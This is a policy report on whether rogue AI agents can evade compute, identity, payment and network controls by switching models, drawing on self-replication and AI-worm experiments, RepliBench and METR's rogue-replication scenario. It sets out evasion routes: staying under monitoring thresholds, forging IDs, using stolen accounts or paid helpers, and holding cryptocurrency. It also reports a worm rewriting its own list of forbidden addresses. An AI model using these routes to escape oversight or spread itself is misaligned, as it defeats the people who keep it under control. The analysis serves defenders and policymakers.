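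## Can an agent escape limits on computing power by changing its model?

An agent can reduce its need for computing power by switching models, but it can't eliminate that need, because every model has to run on a computer. The largest open-weight models fill a whole server or more, while smaller ones fit on a single graphics card. An agent that switches to a smaller model may fall below the size that anyone monitors, but it usually becomes less capable. Limits on computing power therefore still constrain an agent that switches models, though they achieve less as small models improve.

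### Who can cut off an agent's computing power

Most large AI models run on GPUs, processors originally designed for computer graphics. A self-hosted agent has to rent, buy or hijack GPUs, or use slower hardware, and somebody may be able to stop it from doing any of these.

If the agent rents computing power, the data-centre operator can turn off its machines without knowing which model is on them. Working out which customer's machines to turn off is harder, which is one reason for proposals to check the identity of cloud customers.

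If the agent buys its own GPUs, governments could in principle track the chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett considers new chips fairly easy to track because a few factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track, especially if they were smuggled or are in secret military sites.

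Tracking shows where the chips are, but someone still has to check what they are doing. Barnett describes two ways to monitor chips for dangerous uses. A monitor could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or verify that the chips run only approved models. An agent running an unapproved model could evade the second check by switching to an approved one. A monitor that looks for forbidden work should remain effective after a switch, as long as it recognises the work itself rather than patterns specific to one model.

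If the agent hijacks other people's machines, the owners can wipe or disconnect them. This also works no matter which model the agent uses, but the owners first have to notice the intrusion.

Limits on chips would hardly affect a provider-dependent agent, except through its provider.

### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up an amount of memory that is easy to calculate:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

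Quantization can reduce the usual two bytes per parameter to one byte or half a byte. The table applies the formula to two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) and GLM-5.2 (744 billion), and shows how many 80 GB GPUs it would take to hold the weights.

| Bytes per parameter | Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 GB (1 GPU) | 1,488 GB (19 GPUs) |
| 1 | 27 GB (1 GPU) | 744 GB (10 GPUs) |
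| 0.5 | 13.5 GB (1 GPU) | 372 GB (5 GPUs) |

These figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on. An agent accumulates a lot of text during a long task. Even so, Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with up to 80 GB of memory. At half a byte per parameter, the model's weights would fit on a high-end gaming card with 24 GB.

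A model's speed depends partly on how many of its parameters it uses to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and some models use only a fraction of them. One version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion per token. It needs enough memory for all 26 billion, but runs faster than a model of the same size that uses every parameter for each token.

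Several agents can also share one copy of a model by sending their queries to the same server. Memory therefore limits which models the agents can use, and total processing power limits how many agents can run at a useful speed.

### Dropping below a threshold

Suppose a government monitors every cluster (group of linked computers) with more than 640 GB of GPU memory, the amount in eight 80 GB GPUs. Barnett mentions a memory limit on unmonitored clusters as a possible defence against people training a dangerous model across many small sites. Such a limit would also affect which models an agent could run without being monitored.

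An agent running GLM-5.2 at two bytes per parameter would need a monitored cluster. At half a byte per parameter, the same model would fit in an unmonitored cluster, so the agent would not have to switch models. If it switched to Qwen3.6-27B, it would need only one GPU.

If the government lowered the threshold to 80 GB, GLM-5.2 would be above it at all three levels of precision, but Qwen3.6-27B would still be below it. To catch the smaller model, the government would have to monitor single graphics cards, including those in gaming computers, and nearly everyone it monitored would be doing something lawful.

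An agent that gets below a threshold by switching to a smaller model loses less as small models improve, and they are improving quickly. In Palisade's replication experiment, Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as Qwen3.5-122B, an older model with more than four times as many parameters, although the two ran on different scaffolds. An agent that moved from the older model to the newer one would need 54 GB of memory instead of 244 GB and might lose nothing on that task. Air and colleagues say that the barriers to self-replication "are not fixed", and that a capable system might substitute another model or use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one.

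Thresholds for training have a similar problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep catching equally capable models, a government would have to cut its threshold after two years to 1/9 of the original level at the low estimate, or 1/3,600 at the high one. The computing power needed to run a model may fall at a different rate.

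Training is much easier to restrict than running a finished model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors who looked only for very large clusters could find most places where someone might train such a model, but an agent that already had the weights would never need a cluster that large.

### A worm that runs on hijacked GPUs

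An agent that hijacks GPUs doesn't have to pay for them or register as their owner. To test whether an agent could spread this way, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) built a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this one used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it found. The model, published in 2025, fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

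The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They let it run without human help for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Its copies made further copies for up to seven generations.

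Copies of the worm on machines without a GPU sent their queries to infected machines that had one. At the start of each run, GPU machines outside the network answered the queries, standing in for earlier victims. As the worm spread, GPUs inside the network answered a growing share of the queries.

The worm had no provider that could refuse its queries, but it still depended on GPUs. Suppose a similar worm has infected 20 machines, three of which have suitable GPUs. If defenders clean the other 17, the worm can infect them again. If they clean the three with GPUs first, the remaining copies can't work out what to do next unless they can reach another GPU machine. Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm, but this is true only if at least one surviving copy can still reach a machine that runs the model.

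The worm would probably have spread less in a real company, because every machine in the test had at least one exploitable flaw and none had active defences. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* reports that only 44% of individual attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded, so the worm relied on repeated attempts, which active defences might have detected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the study as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide, and a criminal would probably add them.

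The scaffold seems to have mattered a great deal. Earlier evaluations had judged models of this size too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues suspect that the models mainly lacked technical information, and they designed their scaffold to supply it when needed. If they are right, an agent could reduce its need for computing power by changing its scaffold as well as its model. A regulator who tested small models only on a basic scaffold might set a threshold too high.

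The worm also changed its own code several times when something blocked it. Once, it rewrote a list of addresses that it was not supposed to contact. The network stayed isolated because the researchers enforced the limits on it from outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach. Workload monitors would also need to run outside the computers they monitor, since an agent with full control of a computer could disable a monitor running on it.

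### Small models on household devices

Suitable GPUs are much less common than ordinary computers. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes prototype malware that runs its model on the infected machine, and notes that most computers have neither a model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one. At the time, the technique worked only on high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with dedicated AI hardware.

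Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, investigated whether small models could run on cheaper hardware. They first tested whether a model could install the software needed to run a model on an unfamiliar machine. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The hardware ranged from small Nvidia boards to data-centre processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

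In another experiment, they divided the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, which each cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory. No single box could hold the model, but together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, takes 43 minutes.

The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the process without GLM-5.2's help. GLM-5.2 was too large to copy itself onto the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one. Turning off that server would have stopped the spread, because none of the small models tested could complete the process alone.

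The experiments therefore demonstrated parts of a self-replicating agent but not a complete one, because the only model that could carry out replication did not fit on the devices. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, the software executive Gregory Kurtzer also objects that the researchers launched the agents, told them to spread and left the target machines accessible without a login.

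Michael Bailey, a computer security professor at Georgia Tech, made a different criticism in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). He expects a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) to put only a small program on most devices that takes instructions from elsewhere. Those devices would need much less computing power. But the model would still have to run somewhere, and defenders could look for the machines running it.

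Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The estimate relies on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which does not measure replication directly. Small models may also get better at replication without any change to their weights. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones.

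### Can defenders remove copies faster than they spread?

An agent that switches to a small model can use more kinds of hardware, but the weakest hardware makes it very slow. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the TV boxes, setting up a model on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma 4. Tom's Hardware points out that a conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

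Removal is much more effective when growth is slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, it would grow by about 26% a day, and defenders could keep it level by cleaning up 21% of the infected devices each day (1.26 × 0.79 ≈ 1). If it doubled every day, they would have to clean up half of them each day. Either way, the devices would also need protection against reinfection.

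A model divided among many devices is also fragile. Suppose each of the 15 boxes has a 5% chance of going offline on any given day, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 stay online for one day is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Over three days, it is about 10%. The agent could keep spare copies of each part of the model, but it would need more boxes to hold them.

If nobody responded, even slow growth could produce a large population within months. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time at the fastest set-up speed, but each new copy could share that work. Growing from one group of 15 boxes to 133,000 groups, or about two million boxes, takes roughly 17 doublings, which would be 51 days at three days per doubling. Actual growth would slow as the agent ran out of poorly protected devices.

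Even a botnet of two million devices would give an agent little computing power. Anthropic estimates that a botnet of that size, comparable to Kimwolf at its peak, would match about 40 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre GPUs. One H100 is therefore about as useful as 50,000 TV boxes for running a model. A single badly secured GPU server could be more useful to an agent than all the household devices in a city, so defenders should secure and monitor such servers first.

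Defenders can also reduce the number of devices an agent can hijack. Engadget mentions a British law that bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Bailey expects even misbehaving agents to struggle against well-protected devices. Replacing a weak password helps no matter which model the agent runs on, although a more capable model might find another way in.

### Could a rogue population still become large?

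METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that no decisive barrier would stop rogue agents from multiplying on a large scale. In its scenario, agents earn money through fraud, acquire GPUs and run them in many hidden clusters, so that authorities struggle to find them all. METR's staff disagreed about how likely and how important the threat was.

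Success may be unlikely even if no single barrier is decisive. For example, if a group of agents had to obtain a capable model, earn enough money, acquire GPUs and avoid a shutdown, with a 70% chance of success at each step, it would complete all four about 24% of the time. But if many groups tried independently, one might well succeed, and its copies could then spread without repeating every step.

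METR's scenario centers on small clusters, which is where Barnett thinks controls would be weakest. He argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, which might be prohibitively difficult. He also considers the release of autonomous AI models almost impossible to reverse. Barnett is mainly concerned with models much more dangerous than those in the Toronto and Anthropic experiments, but a weaker rogue agent poses a similar practical problem because a smaller model can run in more places.

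Sceptics reply that models are too large to move efficiently and that rogue agents would struggle to obtain enough computing power. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. The TV-box experiment supports the sceptics on performance, since an agent that takes 43 minutes to write a page or two could do little that requires a quick response. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres.

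The Toronto worm is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it ran on proper GPUs. According to Guan and colleagues, millions of GPUs of the classes they used have shipped over the past four years. If 99% of five million such GPUs were in well-monitored data centres, 50,000 would still be elsewhere. Those could support a sizeable population of agents if the agents could find them, break in and stay there.

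Limits on computing power can probably stop rogue agents that use open-weight models from running many copies of the largest ones, but they are unlikely to stop a small population from running small models. The harm that population could do depends on what small models can achieve. If a model that fits on one gaming graphics card could reliably break into other machines and keep itself running, the controls would have to cover gaming computers as well as data centres, and far more people would have to cooperate to shut the agents down.

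## Do identity checks and payment controls hold whatever model is running?

Identity checks and payment controls mostly keep working when an agent changes its model, because they apply to people, companies and accounts. When a bank freezes an account, for example, no model can spend from it. The choice of model matters mainly when an agent tries to open a new account, since a stronger model may be able to forge documents that a weaker one could not. But an agent can get past these controls without changing models, for instance by using a stolen account or paying a person to open one.

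### What a cloud company checks

A cloud company rents out computers over the internet, and its main concern is that the customer will pay. It usually asks for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, sends a code to the phone, and checks with the bank that the card is valid.

A full identity check, called KYC ("know your customer"), also requires an identity document and an image of the user's face. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026) describes one that Anthropic introduced for some users in April 2026. The user provides a passport, driving licence or other official photo ID and takes a live selfie. A specialist company handles the verification, typically in under five minutes. Users who fail can try again, but may lose their accounts if they never pass. If the customer is a company, the seller may look it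 up in a public register and ask who owns it.

Identity checks rely on evidence about a person, so they don't depend on what software an agent runs. ITPro's *Your customers just gave a bot access to their wallet* points out that an agent has no passport and by definition fails every biometric check, so a seller has to verify a person behind it. The seller then recognises the customer by the account, which stays the same whatever model is using it.

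This helps both defenders and agents. An agent can't reopen a closed account by changing its model, but if nobody closes the account, the agent can keep using it in good standing with the next model. A check at sign-up also can't reveal that the customer lost control of the agent six months later. In ITPro's example, an agent buys software on a customer's behalf, the payment clears and nothing looks suspicious, but the seller doesn't know what the customer authorised or whether the permission still holds.

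A verified name is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a hosting company receives a complaint about a server that is scanning strangers' networks. If the company has verified the customer's identity, its staff can phone them. The customer may have forgotten that the agent was running, and can shut down the agent's other servers and accounts too. If the name is false, the company can only turn off the servers it knows about. Identity checks work best against agents that somebody lost or abandoned. They also give the police a suspect when somebody released an agent on purpose.

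### What the law requires

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies can act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers by securing the systems they host, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. Identity checks support most of this, since a record or a ban achieves little if it applies to a made-up person. The paper is mainly about developing and deploying advanced models at large scale, which takes far more computing power than one rogue agent needs.

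In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed making identity checks compulsory for cloud companies. It followed a January 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital-rights group CDT, says companies would have had to record details of each foreign customer, including their name, address, phone number, payment card or cryptocurrency wallet, and the IP address and time of every access. American customers would only have had to show that they were American, so an agent with a stolen American identity might have faced a lighter check than an honest foreign customer.

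The proposal seems never to have taken effect. A policy database's copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, still lists it as a proposal. The rule also rested on a 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*.

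The United States has since introduced a narrower duty aimed at China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. Data centres that already rent computing power to such companies above the rule's threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

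This rule would hardly affect a rogue agent. Its threshold is 12 million points on the government's measure of processing performance, or about 760 H100 GPUs at about 15,800 points each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, but even uncompressed GLM-5.2 needs only about 20. The checks also concern the nationality of a customer's owners, so they would not flag an agent posing as a small firm in Ohio. The rule might still help indirectly if data centres start keeping better records on all their customers.

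The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of it, because the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill to settle the matter by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the bill has not become law.

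The EU does not seem to have a general rule that cloud companies must verify their customers either. But since the end of 2024, cryptocurrency exchanges there have had to collect the names of both parties to a transfer and pass them on.

### Are compulsory checks worth the cost?

Critics of the 2024 proposal raised objections that would apply to any successor. ITIF, a technology think tank, doubted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that identity checks would stop a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts. It also warned that the checks could draw resources away from finding attacks. CDT objected to the amount of personal data companies would have to keep and hand over on demand.

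In defending the proposal, the Commerce Department said it believed that many cloud companies were already collecting the required information, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*. If so, a legal duty would change little at those companies. It would matter most at sellers that don't check customers' identities, which is where an agent without convincing documents would go. If the duty doesn't reach those sellers, it adds little protection against rogue agents.

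*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes broad know-your-customer duties in AI because they could hinder speech and innovation and threaten privacy. It recommends first trying other measures, such as heavier penalties, better enforcement and stronger computer security. But penalties deter people, and a rogue agent may have nobody behind it to punish. Stronger security would work better because it makes break-ins harder for any agent, but it would not stop an agent from renting a server under a false name.

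The privacy objection is weaker if the checks apply only to customers who rent enough computing power to run a capable model. But this threshold, like any threshold for computing power, would have to fall as small models improve.

### Can a model pass an identity check by itself?

The best evidence on this question comes from *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's April 2025 replication tests, which gave seven leading models 20 families of tasks. Several of these concerned money and computing power. One required the model to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, including simulated email and text-message verification, and another required it to make a selfie and a matching photo of a fabricated ID card that would fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) system.

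The models dealt well with sellers of computing power, could handle cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed the identity check. Many of their forged cards were crude drawings made with simple graphics code.

The best model had a better than 50% chance of success within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Such a low success rate may be enough for setting up a server, where a failed attempt does no harm, but a real identity check may lock the account after a few failures.

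The AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better on the identity check, because image generators had already improved since the test. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a success rate of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. That rate covers replication tasks in general, so it doesn't show how often a current model would pass an identity check. A real check may be harder than the simulated one, since a live selfie requires more than a still image.

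The choice of model matters for new accounts. If a check relies on forgery being difficult, an agent may be able to pass it by switching to a model that forges better. The agent may not need a new language model, because it can add a separate image generator to its scaffold.

An agent can also try many sellers. Suppose a forged identity has a 5% chance of passing at each of 20 sellers, independently. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a better model raised the chance at each seller to 30%, at least one would almost certainly accept it. Sellers could reduce this risk by sharing the faces and document numbers from failed attempts, so the agent would need a new identity for each attempt, but they would then be collecting and sharing the kind of data that CDT worries about.

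### Following a payment

An agent with an account at a cloud company or model provider has to keep paying. If it pays by card, the seller passes the card details to a payment processor, which sends them through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The bank approves or declines the payment within seconds, and any of the companies along the way can also refuse it.

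No company has to approve a cryptocurrency payment. A person or an agent can hold cryptocurrency in a wallet, and whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret number, can send the money. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies that keep a steady value, usually one dollar, because a company promises to redeem them. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can block individual wallets. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can block a Bitcoin wallet in this way.

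| Where the agent's money is | Who can refuse a payment | Who can freeze the money |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | The seller, the payment processor, the card network or the issuing bank | The issuing bank |
| Bank account | The sending or receiving bank | The bank |
| Account at a cryptocurrency exchange | The exchange | The exchange |
| Stablecoins in the agent's own wallet | The seller, or the issuer if it blocks the wallet | The issuer, if it has kept that power |
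| Bitcoin in the agent's own wallet | The seller | Nobody without the private key |

Changing the model or scaffold makes no difference to any row of the table, but switching to a cheaper model makes an agent's money last longer. An agent with $3,000 that pays $50 a day for a server can run for 60 days without any income, or for 300 days if it moves to a smaller model on a server that costs $10 a day. Cutting off income works more slowly against an agent that can make this switch, while freezing its savings takes effect as soon as the next bill is due, so defenders who can do only one should freeze the savings.

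### Finance as a chokepoint

Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, thinks that control over money could become one of the most effective ways to govern AI agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog, he compares controlling finance with controlling AI chips. Both finance and chips are measurable and pass through a few large companies that can see what is happening and exclude a customer. Banks and card networks already do this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws. He thinks the system doesn't have to catch everything, as long as it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

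He suggests requiring people to register wallets that agents control, capping how much those wallets can spend or what they can buy, and flagging unusual payments. In high-risk situations, authorities could cut agents off from the payment system, which he describes as a de facto "kill switch". He also values these controls because regulators can loosen or remove them if fears about agents turn out to be exaggerated.

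A spending cap would work on any model, but only for wallets that somebody has registered as an agent's. At $50 a day, an agent could afford one modest server but not a hundred, however capable it was. A rogue agent has no reason to register, so the bank would have to notice that software was operating what looked like a person's account. If the bank recognised agents by the habits of a particular model or scaffold, an agent could avoid the cap by switching to another.

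Commercial products already combine detection with identity checks. Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026) describes a system that detects automated activity, estimates the risk, and in risky cases demands a live check of the person responsible. The live check should still work after a change of model or scaffold, but it never takes place if the system fails to detect the agent. A business could avoid this weakness by requiring a live check for every large payment or change of account details, whether or not it suspects an agent, though that would inconvenience many more people.

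Detecting automation during an identity check doesn't show that anything is wrong, because an agent may be acting legitimately for a customer, as the verification company Regula notes. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* reports a Regula survey in which 44% of cryptocurrency firms had seen customers use AI or automation during identity checks, compared with 31% of firms in other sectors.

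### Agents that hold cryptocurrency

The main objection to Denton's proposal is that an agent can hold cryptocurrency in its own wallet and pay without a bank. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that this access makes new kinds of harm possible. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when certain conditions are met, and its creator may have written it so that nobody can stop it. An agent could use one to keep paying for something after defenders had shut the agent down, until the money ran out. RepliBench provides some practical support for the objection, since the models of early 2025 could already handle cryptocurrency but failed the identity check they would need for a bank account.

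Denton accepts that agents could make payments this way, but replies that most economic activity still runs through regulated companies. Somebody has to convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money at some point, and regulators can watch the exchanges that do this. He also expects that even decentralised systems will come to depend on a few large exchanges and stablecoin issuers.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the agent could earn cryptocurrency and rent a server from a company that accepts it, without ever using an exchange. The hosting company probably needs ordinary money for electricity and wages, however, so regulators can put pressure on it through its bank. They could require it to check its customers or refuse payments from wallets that investigators have linked to crime, but these controls would depend on the company's cooperation.

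Authorities may also be able to trace the money, since most blockchains publish every transaction. If an agent keeps its wallet when it changes models, investigators can connect what it did before and after the switch. It can move the money to a new wallet, but the transfer is usually public. Tracing doesn't stop a payment, though, and the agent may spend the money before investigators trace it.

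The newsletter Hyperdimensional predicts that agents without owners will earn their living from small online jobs and, in many cases, from crime, which may pay better. It warns that shutting all of these agents out of the financial system could leave crime as their only source of income. It favors letting law-abiding agents trade and freezing the assets of the others. However, cutting off an agent's lawful income carries little of this risk if the agent already steals.

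### Ways around the controls that need no switch

A stolen account is perhaps the simplest way around an identity check, because its owner is a real person who has already passed. The owner may not notice until the bill arrives. Live checks at important moments help, since the agent would have to imitate the owner's face on camera. A stronger model might succeed where a weaker one would fail, so even this defence depends somewhat on the model.

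Human helpers are harder to stop. Denton mentions a 2023 test in which GPT-4 hired a person through the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. An agent could likewise pay someone to open an account, and even a perfect identity check would let that person through because their passport and face are genuine. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system "without human enablers". A helper is also a risk for the agent, because the police can find and question the helper, who can also close the account.

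Banks already look for money mules, people who lend out their accounts. Sumsub's product, for example, checks for suspicious patterns across devices, accounts and sessions. A person who opens ten accounts in a week looks suspicious whichever model later uses them.

Some sellers don't check their customers, so an agent can avoid identity checks by finding one of them. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*, predicted that the 2024 proposal would push customers to data centres outside the United States or encourage them to hide behind American "umbrella companies". A registered company can pass an identity check while somebody else uses the computers.

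Authorities can take a long time to act against an intermediary. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a major customer of Nvidia and faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). American officials had investigated it for months before handing the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026. If authorities need a year or more to deal with a large company they have already identified, they will probably struggle to keep up with small hosting firms that open and close within months.

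An agent that runs on hijacked machines avoids both identity checks and payment controls, unless it needs to buy anything besides computing power, such as access to a closed model.

### Identifying the agent itself

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared technical systems that would let a website or business know more about the agents it deals with. These would include identifiers for agents, links between an agent and a legally responsible person or company, and certificates stating facts about how an agent behaves. In a simple version, an identifier would work as follows:

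1. A trusted organisation checks a person's identity and links it to a digital key.
2. The person gives the key to an agent.
3. The agent signs its requests with the key, and each website checks the signature.
4. If the agent misbehaves or the person loses control of it, the organisation cancels the key, and websites stop accepting it.

Whether an identity check still holds after an agent switches models depends on what the identifier refers to. The newsletter Hyperdimensional proposes identifiers for agents with a responsible person and separate identifiers for agents without one. For the second group, it considers identifying either the individual agent or its model family.

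| The identifier refers to | After a change of model | After a change of scaffold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible person | Still valid | Still valid | Somebody may steal or lend the key |
| One agent | Still valid if the agent keeps its key | Still valid if the agent keeps its key | The agent can discard the key and apply for another |
| A model family | No longer accurate | Still valid | A ban also hits lawful agents on the same model |

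An identifier linked to a person should still identify an agent after a change of model, because the key and the person stay the same. A website that cancelled an agent's access could therefore be sure that the same key wouldn't work if the agent switched models. Any copies of the agent that shared the key would also lose access at once. The website might also detect two copies if they signed requests from different continents at the same moment.

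The key would not prove that the agent still ran the model its owner had chosen. If a certificate states that an agent runs a particular, well-tested model, that statement becomes false as soon as the agent switches models, but the certificate's signature remains valid. For a provider-dependent agent, the model provider could confirm each answer by signing it. Nobody outside could do this for a self-hosted agent unless its hardware could prove what it was running.

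Identifying agents by model family would work badly against rogue agents. Hyperdimensional raises the idea of blacklisting all ownerless agents on a model if enough of them commit crimes, which would give the AI systems that help build new models a reason to make those models behave. But a guilty agent could switch to another model family, while law-abiding agents still using the blacklisted model would lose access.

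Keys that expire quickly would help with abandoned agents. If a person had to renew an agent's key every week, an abandoned agent would lose access within seven days, even if nobody had noticed that it was rogue. Lawful agents would also stop working whenever their owners forgot to renew their keys, so businesses might prefer longer renewal periods for low-risk tasks and shorter ones for moving money or renting servers.

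A more basic problem with all of these schemes is that a rogue agent can leave out its identifier and pose as a human visitor. Websites could refuse visitors without identifiers only if people had them too. The newsletter Hyperdimensional therefore argues for giving people identifiers as well, designed so that people could still speak anonymously. A social network could confirm that a user was human without learning their name, while a cloud company renting out large amounts of computing power would have to know the customer's identity. The newsletter adds that nobody is close to building such a system, and doubts that Americans would trust their government to run one.

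## Which network controls still work after a switch?

Most network controls still work after an agent changes its model or scaffold, because they limit which machines can connect to each other, whatever software those machines run. The main exception is a filter that blocks traffic to known model providers, which does not stop an agent that runs its own model. But an agent usually has to transfer a very large file before it can run its own model, and defenders may notice the transfer.

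### What each control depends on

A company's firewall, the device or program that decides which network connections to allow, can block the addresses of known model providers. This prevents a provider-dependent agent on one of the company's computers from reaching its model. The agent can evade the block by switching to an unlisted provider or to a model on a machine it controls. Canale and Soulis's detector, with its catalogue of 184 addresses, had the same weakness.

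The filter also works only on networks that the defender runs. If the agent rents its own server, the hosting company would have to install the filter, and many of that company's lawful customers send queries to the same providers.

A company can list the connections it allows and refuse all others. Suppose a payroll server needs to contact only a bank, a tax office and the company's own database. If the list contained only those three addresses, an agent on the server could not download weights from a public site or reach any model provider, even one the company had never heard of. An agent that already had a model on the server would keep running, but it could connect only to those three addresses. Lists like this suit machines with a fixed job. They are much harder to write for a programmer's computer, which may contact hundreds of sites in a day.

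Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, which limits how many computers an agent can attack directly, whichever model it runs on. In an undivided network of 1,000 computers, an agent on one computer can try to break into the other 999. If the network is divided into 20 segments of 50 computers, the agent can directly try only the other 49 in its segment, and it has to get through a guarded gateway to reach the rest.

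But a stronger model may be better at getting through the gateway. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, became the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. The same model, one of the most capable, struggled to get into a hardened network with active defenders, so good defences still helped.

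Segmentation does less to stop an agent that already has authorised access. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that office agents work inside an organisation's trusted systems, so an attacker may only have to redirect one instead of breaking in. If such an agent went rogue, its connections would pass through the firewall as normal traffic until somebody withdrew its permissions.

Patching a flaw stops every intruder from using it, whatever model the intruder runs on. The Toronto worm spread through a network in which every machine had at least one exploitable flaw. Users have to install patches quickly, because models can now turn a published fix into an attack before most users have installed it.

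Domain seizure and removal by a hosting company target the domain names and servers the agent uses. To seize a domain, authorities have the company that manages the name point it to a different server, often one the authorities control. Anyone who uses the name to reach the agent then reaches that server instead. The agent can register a new name, but it would have to do that with any model. When a hosting company removes a server, everything running on it stops.

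Someone needs the authority to order these steps. Csernatoni and Pawlak list hosting among the choke points on which autonomous cyber operations depend, and argue that oversight has to cover the legal authority to cut off hostile actors. A hosting company can usually act under its own contract if a server is attacking strangers, but it has less reason to act against an agent that pays its bills and draws no attention.

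### Trading one trace for another

Suppose an agent sends a provider 1,000 queries a day, and each query and its answer total 100 kilobytes. That is 100 megabytes a day, which is easy to miss in a busy network, but it goes to the same few addresses every day. If the agent switches to a model it runs itself, those queries stop. In the largest open-model case that Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested, each copy of the weights was about 119 GB. Transferring one copy would take more data than the agent had exchanged with its provider in three years.

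Other switches also exchange one trace for another:

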